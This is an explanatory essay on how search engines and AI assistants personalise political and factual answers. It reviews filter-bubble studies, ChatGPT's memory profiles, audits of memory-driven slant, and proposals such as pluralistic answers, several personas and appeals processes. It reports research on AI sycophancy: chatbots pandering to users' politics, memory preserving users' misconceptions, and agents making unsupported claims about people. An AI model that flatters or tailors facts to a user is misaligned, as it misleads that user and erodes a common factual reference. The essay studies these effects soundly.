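For *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2013), Aniko Hannak and colleagues had 200 people run 80 Google searches each. Because Google's results vary by chance, the researchers ran the same searches at the same time from blank accounts and counted only the differences beyond those found between the blank accounts. On average, 11.7% of results differed because of personalisation. To find the cause, they then created accounts with different ages, sexes, search histories and browsing histories. Only the user's location and whether the user had signed in to Google had a measurable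 effect.

Ronald Robertson and colleagues (2023), in *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search*, used a browser extension to record what Americans saw and clicked around the 2018 and 2020 elections. People visited more news that matched their politics, and more unreliable news, than Google had shown them.

Pariser's idea was more likely to hold for Facebook's feed, because it shows people what their friends and favourite pages post. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 23,377 users in the autumn of 2020. For three months, the researchers cut the content that one group saw from like-minded sources by about a third. This had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false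 claims. Three months may be too short to undo the effects of years of Facebook use, and the election exposed everyone to politics whatever their feed showed.

Pariser seems to have overestimated how much Google would personalise results and underestimated how much people select content for themselves. But a company can personalise more whenever it thinks that will be profitable.

### From ranking pages to writing answers

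These findings apply only partly to assistants. A search engine ranks other people's pages, and two people who open the same page read the same text. An assistant writes the text, so it can change the emphasis or confidence of an answer while citing the same sources. Search users also see several headlines at once, which may remind them that other accounts exist.

Robertson's finding about people's own choices probably applies to assistants too. People choose what to ask an assistant and how to word it, and GPT-4o often accepted false premises in the questions about German parties. Unlike a web page, an assistant can also adapt to what its user seems to want.

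In a British trial, people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned as much as people who searched the web, according to *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025). The paper's survey found that as many as 13% of eligible voters may have used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 general election.

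### How an assistant adapts to its user

Besides using standing instructions and memory, an assistant can infer things about its user. People who never mention politics may still reveal a good deal through their job, town or choice of words, and more as the conversation goes on, for instance by objecting to an answer.

Chatbots readily adapt their answers when given the user's politics. Lazovich's *Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs* tested this on ChatGPT-3.5 in 2023 and found that it described politicians and news outlets on the user's side more favourably. Three years later, researchers at the University of Campinas in Brazil found that models still tended to mirror users' views when given their politics (La Banca, 2026). *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) similarly found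 that answers about the election were sensitive to demographic information about the user. But few people state their party before asking a question, so in everyday use the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations probably matters more.

ChatGPT's memory began in 2024 as a list of short notes on details it selected during conversations. In 2025 OpenAI added a background process called "dreaming", which combines information from many conversations without the user asking for it, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. A more capable version followed in June 2026, and OpenAI's *Dreaming* presents it as a way to keep memory accurate over several years. This version writes a prose profile of the user, with categories such as work, hobbies and travel, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. The profile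 changes with the user's circumstances, so a note about a trip planned for July does not stay unchanged all year.

Users can correct the profile ChatGPT builds of them, switch memory off, or open a temporary chat that neither uses memory nor adds to it. But they can't see everything ChatGPT has kept, Tom's Guide reports in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*. Removing a fact completely can mean deleting it from the profile, saved notes, old chats, files and connected apps, according to an OpenAI help page.

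Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 notes that the older system had saved. The notes came from data that 80 ChatGPT users requested under European privacy law and gave to the researchers. Users had explicitly asked for only 4% of the notes. About 84% were directly grounded in what the user had said, and 52% contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure in career decisions.

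Few of the notes can have been openly political. Only 7% contained data that European law classes as especially sensitive, a category that includes political opinions, and most of those concerned health. The figure is rough, because an AI model classified the notes and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time. A model may still be able to infer someone's politics from notes about their job or religion.

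Most personalisation is harmless or useful. A vegetarian who asks for a recipe wants the assistant to remember that they don't eat meat. Problems arise with questions that should get the same answer whoever asks. *PersistBench* (2026) uses the term "memory-induced sycophancy" for cases where a stored belief or trait of the user inappropriately influences the answer to such a question. Sycophancy in general is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy.

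### The Princeton audit

The best test so far of what memory does to political answers is the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), because it used real people's accounts. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, the project, which is based at Princeton University, recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine. All five states had competitive Senate races. The audit had four steps:

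1. Participants told the researchers their party, ideology and voting intention. The researchers did not pass this on to ChatGPT, though it may have inferred some of it from earlier chats.
2. A browser extension sent a set of questions through each participant's own account. They covered the Senate candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for. One asked how tariffs had affected the country.
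3. The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Participants read the answers and could hide anything private before sharing them.
4. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They saw all four answers to a question together, in random order, and did not know which had used memory.

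The repeats matter because ChatGPT rarely gives exactly the same answer twice. For example, if two answers without memory differed by 0.5 points on average, and an answer with memory differed from one without it by 0.6, memory would account for only 0.1 points. The researchers found that memory added 0.12 standard deviations to the difference between answers, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale.

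Answers with memory also moved toward the user's own party, by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or about 0.08 points. If the shift was equal for both parties, memory moved the answers given to a Democrat and a Republican about 0.16 points further apart, which neither user would be likely to notice.

ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote, and both used memory. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone, so they think the slant came from what the answers emphasised. Memory changed answers to questions about news the most. Answers with memory were also 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, according to a passage quoted by Tameez (2026) in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*.

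The average shift can be small even when the answers change a lot for a few people. If one user in ten got a shift of 0.8 points and everyone else got none, the average would still be 0.08. One Michigan Democrat, who cared most about protecting democracy, got a neutral answer without memory, but with memory the answer scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate.

An answer that moves toward the user's side can also become more balanced. An Ohio Republican who cared most about prescription drug costs got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. Americans tend to see chatbots' default answers as leaning left, so personalisation might reduce the slant in answers to Republicans and increase it in answers to Democrats. The audit did not measure accuracy, so it can't show whose answers improved.

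The results are preliminary, and the researchers say the numbers may change. Everyone sent questions that the researchers had written, so the audit doesn't measure the effect of people's own wording. Switching memory off also doesn't remove all personalisation, since ChatGPT can often still see a user's name and rough location. For both reasons, the audit probably understates how much answers differ between users in ordinary use. The AI judges may have political leanings, but a constant lean would cancel out when comparing answers with and without memory.

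### A larger effect with simulated users

In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and Grok with simulated users in January and February 2026. A DeepSeek model played one of five political characters, ranging from a right-wing populist to an anti-establishment progressive, in a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone. The character argued with the chatbot about immigration, elections and vaccines without stating its ideology. It tried to change the chatbot's position, and ended the conversation with a codeword once it judged that it had succeeded or never would. The paper's abstract reports that the chatbots moved toward the simulated user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations.

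That figure is hard to interpret because it seems to depend on the simulated user's judgement that it had won the argument, and because agreeing was sometimes correct. One character argued that American elections are secure and that doctors and regulators should decide whether vaccines are safe. An accurate chatbot would agree with most of this whoever said it. Even the right-wing populist held some views that few people would reject, for example that individuals have a right to question official medical claims.

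The questions asked after each conversation are better evidence because their wording never changed. One asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. GPT-4o said no outright to more than 85% of the centrist and liberal characters, but to only about 60% to 70% of the right-wing populists. The rest typically got an answer that acknowledged "concerns" or "allegations" before saying that investigations had found no evidence. But GPT-4o almost always rejected the idea that vaccines do more harm than good, and it blamed human activity for global warming whatever the character's politics. Personalisation seems to affect factual answers least where the consensus is strong and the question leaves little room to hedge.

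The chatbots also recommended different reading to different characters. Grok made 98% of its recommendations of the left-wing writer Naomi Klein to the progressive character. If people followed such advice, an assistant could lead them to different facts even while its own answers stayed the same.

The two studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Princeton audit | *AI Pandering* |
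|---|---|---|
| Users | 160 people in their own accounts | An AI model playing five characters |
| Source of personalisation | Earlier conversations | Arguments in the same conversation |
| What the users did | Asked set questions | Tried to change the chatbot's mind |
| Chatbots | ChatGPT in November 2026 | GPT-4o and Grok in early 2026 |
| Main measure | Average change in slant | Share of conversations that moved toward the user's view |
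| Main result | 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's party | 60% to 90% |

The gap between the main results is partly due to their different units. A chatbot that concedes a minor point in 80% of its conversations may have shifted its position only slightly in each. The Princeton researchers also subtracted what the same person would have got without memory, while the 60% to 90% figure includes agreement that any user would have got.

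Persistent argument probably affects chatbots more than memory does. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) had users push back against a model for ten turns. The model became more likely to adopt the user's view as the conversation went on. Only rebuttals full of personal language and experience significantly increased this tendency, while ordinary personalisation did not.

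Bisbee and colleagues describe their estimates as an upper limit, because their characters expressed their politics more clearly than most people do. They also examined 7,674 real political conversations with older versions of ChatGPT, and scored the user's and ChatGPT's vocabulary from −1 (entirely liberal terms, such as "undocumented worker") to +1 (entirely conservative ones, such as "illegal immigrant"). For each one-point difference in the user's score, ChatGPT's differed by 0.32. Some of this is normal in conversation, since people also tend to pick up each other's words, but it shows that chatbots adapt to real users who give much weaker signals than the characters did.

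### Does memory make models more agreeable?

Experiments on flattery and factual errors suggest that memory can have a larger effect than the Princeton audit found. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of conversations from 38 American students, who averaged 90 queries each. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They compared how often the answers did not suggest the user had done anything wrong when the model had no information about the user, the student's full chat history, or a short memory profile made from that history.

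| Model | No user information | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile had more effect than the full conversations it summarised. Jain and colleagues suspect that the accompanying instruction to personalise mattered more than the information in the profile. If so, a company could reduce the problem by changing that instruction. Llama also became 15 points more agreeable when given conversations unrelated to the user, so some apparent personalisation may be an effect of long input.

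The same study found a different pattern for politics. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explained a possible policy on each of ten subjects, such as immigration and taxes, with and without the student's chat history, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Chat history made no significant difference on average, but explanations matched the student's views more closely when the model could infer them. A model that inferred them very accurately scored about a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale than one that could not infer any. This fits the Princeton result, since the average effect would be small across many users whose chats reveal little about politics.

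Memory can also preserve a user's mistake after the assistant has corrected it. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) created conversations in which users expressed plausible misconceptions about science, medicine and moral questions. They compared models that used one of three memory systems with models that could refer to the conversation itself. The memory systems raised the rate of sycophancy by up to 40%, and the researchers mainly blame the way these systems shorten conversations. For instance, if a user says that antibiotics cure colds and the assistant explains that they don't, a memory system that keeps only the user's half of the exchange will later give the assistant the false belief without the correction. Three small changes to the memory system greatly reduced the problem.

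### Certainty and extremity

A chatbot that agrees with people may leave their views uncorrected and also make them surer of those views. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Steve Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Short conversations with a chatbot that agreed with them made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that disagreed had the opposite effect. One-sided facts caused the shift in opinion and validation only made the conversation more enjoyable, so a chatbot that stopped complimenting its users could still make them more extreme.

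People also preferred the agreeable chatbot and thought it was unbiased, while they thought the disagreeable one was highly biased. Both sides could therefore accept an assistant that flatters them, even if it gives them no facts in common.

Myra Cheng and colleagues (2026) found something similar in personal conflicts. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) summarises their results. Chatbots validated users almost 50% more than other people did when judging the same situation. Sycophantic chatbots made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet people trusted these chatbots more.

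In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, the psychologists Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths (2026) explain how a chatbot can make people more certain by agreeing with them, even if it says nothing false. In their experiment, 557 people tried to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, using examples from a chatbot. Someone who guesses "even numbers" and then sees only even numbers will become more confident, even if the real rule is "any increasing numbers". An ordinary chatbot hindered discovery and raised confidence about as much as one instructed to flatter. People given examples chosen at random from those that fit the real rule discovered it five times as often. Columbia Journalism Review applies the argument to news, where an assistant that selects stories to fit its user's beliefs could produce the same "feedback loop".

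Not every experiment has found that agreement makes people more extreme. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot that posed as a member of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them. People who talked to an agreeing member of their own party ended up no more extreme on the issue than the other groups. People became warmer toward the other party when the chatbot posed as one of its members but agreed with them. Almost all the effects on feelings about the parties had disappeared a month later.

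The result may differ from Rathje's because of how Kim and colleagues measured opinion. Participants rated their agreement with a summary of the view they had just written down, and most presumably started near the top of the scale, which left little room to become more extreme. Both studies also used chatbots told to agree or disagree, so neither shows how much an ordinary assistant with memory would change people's opinions.

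### Do small shifts add up?

The Princeton audit measured answers over four days, but people may use the same assistant for years. Whether a 0.08-point shift matters in the long run depends on how people combine successive answers.

People may move part of the way toward each answer, as in Burn-Murdoch's simulation. If the default answer to a question is c, a chatbot with memory gives a Democrat c − 0.08 and a Republican c + 0.08. If each conversation moves them a fifth of the way toward the answer they get, they will eventually settle close to those two answers, about 0.16 points apart, wherever they started. In this case the chatbot still brings them much closer together, and personalisation only stops them from agreeing completely.

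But people may instead treat each answer as new evidence. Suppose someone thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each answer is slanted just enough to multiply the odds by 1.02. After 100 answers the odds are 1.02¹⁰⁰, or about 7 to 1, so this person is 88% sure. Someone whose assistant leans equally far the other way will be 88% sure of the opposite. Each has mistakenly counted 100 answers as independent evidence when all of them depended on one profile. Batista and Griffiths's participants made a similar mistake within a single session.

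Real people probably do some of each. The shift itself could grow, since Jain and colleagues found more political mirroring when a model had more accurate information about its user. After two weeks of chats, students rated GPT 4.1 Mini's descriptions of their politics as at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%. A profile built over several years would presumably reveal more.

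There are reasons to expect slower growth. In the conversations that Bisbee and colleagues simulated, the similarity between the chatbot's text and the user's rose by only 0.0016 per turn, and most of the adaptation happened early. Typical similarity values were between 0.7 and 0.8, where 1 means identical in meaning. GPT 5.1 did not become significantly more agreeable with memory, so newer models may be less prone to the effect, although it was the only model of its generation in the study. Under OpenAI's policy, ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asks, but Dash and colleagues found that it often did.

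Personalised arguments don't seem to be much more persuasive than generic ones. In Kobi Hackenburg's experiments, tailoring a chatbot's arguments to a person's age or politics made them only slightly more persuasive, according to PsyPost. Giving people a lot of facts and statistics worked best. Personalisation may therefore matter mainly because it affects which facts a person gets.

None of these studies followed the same people long enough to settle the question. Researchers could test it by switching memory off for a random group of regular users for a year, then comparing their political beliefs and how certain they were with those of users who kept it on.

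### Personal agents

Companies now sell agents that know more about their users than a chatbot does and act for them without waiting for a question. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026 for people on its more expensive plans, and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with the company's agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That total may include people who tried Muse once and stopped.

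Someone's inbox and purchases can reveal their politics even if they never discuss politics with an assistant. An agent that chose news for its user could also both select stories, as Pariser worried about, and rewrite them, as assistants do. The user would have no question or list of results to compare with anyone else's. The Princeton method would be hard to apply to such an agent because it depends on sending everyone the same question.

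## One shared assistant or many: models of group learning and proposed designs

Personalisation may give different facts to people who disagree, but a single assistant that answers everyone alike gives everyone the same mistakes. How much this harms a group depends largely on how similar its members' mistakes were before they had the assistant.

### Why shared errors matter

Suppose 100 people each estimate how many jobs a new tariff will eliminate, and they make a joint decision based on the average. If their errors are independent, the high and low guesses mostly cancel out. But if they have all read the same misleading article, most of them err in the same direction, and averaging helps much less.

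The variance of an unbiased estimate is its average squared error. If each of n estimates has variance s, and any two people's errors have correlation r, the average of all n estimates has variance s × (r + (1 − r)/n). The table applies this formula to three invented groups of 100 people.

| Group | Variance of each person's estimate | Variance of the group's average |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors (r = 0) | 1 | 0.01 |
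| Correlated errors (r = 0.3) | 1 | 0.307 |
| Everyone adopts one assistant's answer | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The 100 people with correlated errors do only about as well as three independent people. Adding more people would barely help, because the variance of their average can't fall below 0.3.

People who adopt the assistant's answer are individually far more accurate than anyone in the other two groups. Their average is still twice as bad as the independent group's, because 100 copies of one answer contain no more information than one copy. But it is about 15 times better than the average of the group with correlated errors. With these numbers, the assistant improves a group's average whenever people's errors would otherwise have a correlation above about 0.01. The correlation is surely higher than that among people who watch the same news and talk to each other, so a shared assistant this accurate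 would probably help the group as well as its members.

The group could do better still by keeping some independence. If independent people gave the assistant's answer a third of the weight and their own estimate two-thirds, their average would have a variance of about 0.007, lower than with either source alone. But someone who wants the most accurate answer for themselves should give the assistant about 98% of the weight. If everyone does this, the group loses information from people's own estimates, and its variance goes back up to about 0.019.

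The formula covers only random error. Adding more users does not reduce an assistant's bias. Personalisation can make errors differ between users, but this does not necessarily help. If one assistant flattered the left and another flattered the right equally, the average of all beliefs might not change, but each side would be more wrong and further from the other.

### People who learn from an AI that learns from them

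In practice, people also influence each other, and assistants learn from what people write. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study this loop mathematically. They build on the DeGroot model, in which people repeatedly average their beliefs with those of the people they listen to:

1. Each person starts with one estimate of an unknown number, which equals the truth plus some random error. Nobody gets any further evidence.
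2. In each round, everyone adopts a weighted average of the beliefs around them.
3. An AI aggregator takes its own weighted average of everyone's beliefs. The weights represent how much each person contributes to its training data. Its new output is ρ times its old output plus (1 − ρ) times this average, so a low ρ means that it updates quickly.
4. From the second round on, each person gives some weight to the AI's output and the rest to other people.

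Everyone ends up with the same belief, with or without the AI. The best belief they could reach is the simple average of all the first estimates. The learning gap is the distance between that average and the belief they do reach.

A gap appears when some people have too much influence. In an invented example, a majority group is twice the size of a minority group, and two people in the same group are five times as likely to be connected as two people in different groups. The AI keeps half its old output in each round (ρ = 0.5). Everyone gives the AI 20% of the weight, except in the last row. The majority has two-thirds of the people, so it should have 67% of the influence on the final belief.

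| Case | Majority's influence |
|---|---|
| No AI | 76% |
| AI trained on both groups in proportion to their size | 72% |
| AI with 90% of its training weight on the majority | 82% |
| AI trained in proportion, but the minority gives it 90% of the weight and the majority 5% | 78% |

An AI trained in proportion to group size reduces the learning gap in the second row and increases it in the last row, where people in the minority mostly replace their own group's knowledge with an answer based largely on the majority's.

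Acemoglu and colleagues' main theorem concerns this fragility. If the AI updates faster than some threshold, essentially no fixed training weights improve learning at every level of segregation within a given range and under every pattern of reliance on the AI. If it updates more slowly, some weights do. Fast updating causes trouble because the AI keeps learning from beliefs it has just shaped. An assistant that searches the web may in effect update quickly even if its maker seldom retrains it, because new text can reach its answers within days.

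This is a demanding test, because weights that helped almost everywhere but failed in one extreme case would not count as an improvement. When the majority is twice the size of the minority, the range used in the proof includes cases where people are more than 40 times as likely to have connections within their group as across groups, though the result may also hold for narrower ranges. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that a fast-updating AI will help, but it doesn't show that such an AI usually does harm.

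Giving the minority extra weight in training is not a reliable fix either. When people rely on the AI only a little, the extra weight helps if the groups are moderately segregated but overcorrects if they mix freely. It also does harm when the groups hardly talk to each other.

### Local and global aggregators

Acemoglu and colleagues then consider two topics, each of which only one group knows about first-hand. One group might know the local hospitals and the other the local industries. Each topic has a local aggregator, which learns only from the group that knows the topic. That group also relies on the aggregator more than the other group does. Local aggregators improve learning on both topics compared with having no aggregator, however fast they update. If a single global aggregator replaces them, learning gets worse on at least one topic. The global aggregator uses the same training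 weights for both topics, so it can't give more weight to the hospital group on hospitals and to the industry group on industry.

"Local" here means trained on people close to the subject, not tailored to a user's politics. AP's election count is local in this sense because freelancers collect totals at county offices, though everyone gets the same result. An assistant that told conservatives and liberals different things about vaccines would not be local, because neither group has special first-hand knowledge of the subject.

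Several assumptions limit what the model can tell us about real assistants:

- The AI learns only from people's beliefs. Real companies also train on research papers and official records, and an assistant can look up a certified election result.
- The global aggregator can't tell who knows about which topic. A real assistant can rely on doctors for medicine and farmers for crops, which makes it more like a set of local aggregators.
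- People who know nothing about a topic start with a belief of zero, which the global aggregator averages in as if it were information.
- People never notice that the AI's answer partly repeats their own opinions, and they never change how much they rely on it.
- Everyone eventually agrees, so the model can show people agreeing on something false but can't show lasting polarisation.

The result of the comparison between local and global aggregators depends heavily on the second and third assumptions. It supports using specialised sources more strongly than it supports giving each community its own assistant. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest extending the model to several global aggregators and to mixtures of global and local ones, which would be closer to the current market.

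### The same facts with different explanations

One compromise is to give everyone the same verdict on a factual claim but explain it in terms that suit each user. People who compared answers would find the same verdict, even if the assistant had cited different newspapers to them.

Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, tested something like this with 1,265 people around the 2024 US election. Participants rated on a 5-point scale how much they believed statements on subjects such as immigration and inflation. A control group then saw three other participants' responses. The rest saw two participants' responses and a message from a chatbot that had the correct true-or-false answer. The chatbot predicted which news sources and style of argument each person preferred, then wrote its message using articles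 from ten left-wing, right-wing and centrist outlets.

Beliefs moved toward the truth by an average of 0.35 points with the chatbot and 0.10 without it. About 70% of the people who saw the chatbot's messages chose to follow it at least once. The human participants they followed also had more accurate beliefs than those the control group followed, so the benefit might spread beyond the conversation with the chatbot.

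The experiment shows that tailored explanations can work, but it doesn't show that the tailoring helped, because no one was given the same facts in a standard message. Hackenburg's experiments suggest that tailoring would have added little. *Just the Facts* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that sceptics need special treatment. In one of its experiments, conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an estimated 8.7 points among people with below-average trust in AI and 11.9 points among those with above-average trust.

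The main risk is that an assistant that tailors its explanations to each user will also tailor the facts. If it picks evidence the user will find congenial, it may leave out evidence that complicates the conclusion. Proma and colleagues told their chatbot which statements were true. They warn that a similar chatbot with malicious instructions could spread misinformation, and the user would have no obvious way to notice.

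### Limits on personalisation

A company could also let users change some things about an assistant and not others. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, propose three levels of control, in which no level may override the one above it:

1. The law forbids some content outright, such as incitement to genocide.
2. Each company sets its own rules for behaviour that is legal but harmful or disputed. One might let users give an assistant far-left or far-right values, while another might allow only centrist ones.
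3. Users control the rest, such as style, reading level and what the assistant remembers.

Kirk and colleagues want to keep some personalisation because a single default also imposes somebody's values. They cite an early OpenAI system that described weddings mainly in Western terms. Someone in India who asks what a wedding looks like should probably get a different answer from someone in Texas, and the two can still share a common set of facts.

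The second level matters most for a common reference. A company could let users choose the length, language and examples in an answer but forbid changes to its factual claims. This would protect agreement on the facts while keeping answers nearly as useful. But the Princeton audit attributed the slant it found to emphasis, which a rule about factual claims would not cover. If companies forbade different changes, their users could still get different facts. Political groups could also fight over which changes to forbid.

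Kirk and colleagues proposed the three levels but did not test them. Auditors could use the Princeton method to check whether a company was following its own limits.

### Answers that show several views

Many disputes don't have one correct answer, and an assistant that picks a side on abortion won't remain a common reference for long. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, suggest that an assistant could present every reasonable answer to such a question. They call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of politically acceptable opinion.

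They define an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if an overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree with it. They define it as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it.

Read literally, the last condition makes a view reasonable however good the evidence against it. Most Republicans told CNN in 2023 that Biden's election was not legitimate, so an assistant that followed the definition would present two sides of a question that has one answer. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge the risk of false balance and suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, though they say that models at the time were bad at this. A later survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), uses a better target, which is views that people have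 checked for relevance or defensibility, however common they are. Each side will still want to influence who does the checking.

Sorensen and colleagues describe two other kinds of pluralism. A steerable model takes on whatever perspective the user asks for, which is a form of personalisation. A distributional model gives each answer as often as people in a given population would. Such a model is useful for simulating a survey, but as a source of facts it would repeat common mistakes as often as people make them.

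*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one small model trained to present several views by itself. An earlier system needed a group of models and another model to summarise their output. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes benchmarks that count how many of the opinions found among people also appear in a model's answers. These benchmarks measure the text of the answers, not what readers learn from it.

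Readers in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study rated unslanted answers highest, so an assistant may be more acceptable to both sides if it shows several views on questions of value. It also has to tell users when one side is wrong about the facts.

### Several visible personas

Ghosh and colleagues go further and propose replacing the single voice with several. In their mock-up, a sceptic, an optimist, a fact-checker and a philosopher each answer the user's question, and the user has to weigh their responses. They want to keep people from accepting a finished answer without thinking, and to make it obvious when a subject is disputed.

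The characters usually run on the same underlying model, so they may share its mistakes. Four characters whose errors had a correlation of 0.9 would provide about as much information as 1.08 independent sources. Users who saw all four agree would probably find the agreement more convincing than they should. Ghosh and colleagues describe an experiment by Song and colleagues in which several AI agents shifted people's opinions on subjects such as self-driving cars more than a single agent did, and younger and less educated people were more susceptible. A company could exploit this by designing a panel whose members seem to disagree but all lead users toward the same conclusion.

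Users who pick their own panel of characters may choose only critics they are comfortable with, and a panel that seems diverse in one country may leave out important views in another. Political labels can also reduce trust. Kim and colleagues found that people trusted AI less after talking to a chatbot that contradicted what they expected of its supposed party than after talking to one that posed as a member of their own party and agreed with them. This exploratory result suggests that a persona may have to behave like a stereotype to be believed.

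Some evidence supports giving the characters real independence. In another study that Ghosh and colleagues cite, AI agents with different roles produced more original ideas by discussing a task than a single agent did by playing each role in turn. But more original ideas are not necessarily more accurate, and researchers have mostly evaluated such systems with automated scores or expert ratings. Few have studied how the public uses them over time.

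### Competing general assistants

The simplest alternative to one shared assistant is several that each try to serve everyone. If half of the people in the earlier example used one assistant and half used another, equally accurate one with independent errors, the variance of the group's average would fall from 0.02 to 0.01. If the two assistants' errors had a correlation of 0.8, it would fall only to 0.018. The benefit therefore depends on how different the assistants are, and assistants trained on similar text may make similar mistakes.

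*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared how six assistants, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4, affected people's opinions. Most of the 4,088 American participants discussed policy proposals on subjects such as taxes, voting and chatbots, while the rest talked about travel. The researchers compared the changes in opinion with those in earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the subject in small groups.

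Opinions tended to move in the same directions as in the deliberative polls, which is a good sign. The six assistants had very similar effects, with no significant difference between them overall. This suggests that people who use different assistants may still get much the same account, but also that the assistants may do little to correct each other's mistakes.

The AI conversations left the average gap between Democrats and Republicans practically unchanged (+0.03 points on an 11-point scale), while the gap shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls. The assistants had no instructions to persuade anyone, so this is some evidence against the argument that ordinary use of chatbots makes beliefs converge. But the questions were about policy, and people can come to agree on facts while still wanting different policies.

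Competition among assistants protects against capture. A government that wanted to hide something would have to influence every major assistant, as Montesinos had to do with Peru's television channels. The risk is that companies start competing for users on one political side, as Gab has done. People then choose the assistant that agrees with them, and having several assistants mainly benefits those who consult more than one.

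### Separate agents for separate users

The choice between one assistant and many also arises when agents act for people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving a whole group with a team of agents, one for each person, in groups that shared a limited resource such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The study didn't examine beliefs, so it can't show whether personal assistants make people's knowledge better or worse.

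The table shows results for two Claude models, with separate agents that could message each other. The first two rows give the value achieved as a share of the best possible value. The third row gives the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
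|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In a fourth setting, where agents arranged group meals and trips, a single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as separate agents did. The separate agents often placed the order before a message about the request had reached them. According to an AI judge, Claude agents also made unsupported claims about people, such as what somebody wanted, in more than half of these team runs. The researchers did not check the AI judge against human judgement.

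Some of the failures were fairly easy to fix. Separate Opus agents with better booking instructions succeeded with 95.3% of urgent patients, more than the single agent had without those instructions. Blocking an order until the agent had read its messages made 73% of the previously failed Opus runs succeed. But the fixes differed between settings, and they require someone with authority over all the agents. There may be no such person when people each bring an agent from a different company.

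A group that shares a budget needs its agents to coordinate, but a group trying to find out whether a claim is true benefits from sources that make independent mistakes. The study is most relevant to personal agents that pass information to each other, because an unsupported claim could then reach many people without anyone asking about it.

### Published rules and appeals

A shared assistant would be easier to accept if people who thought it was wrong could challenge its answers, as they can on Wikipedia. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave, which lets critics compare an answer with the company's rules. Ghosh and colleagues object that a small group within one company writes each document for users worldwide.

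An appeals process could go further by letting users challenge factual claims. Reviewers from different political backgrounds would examine the evidence, and the company would publish their decision with reasons. This could protect accuracy, and it could help with common knowledge because both sides would see that people they trust had accepted the answer. X's Community Notes is a partial model, because its corrections also need support from both sides.

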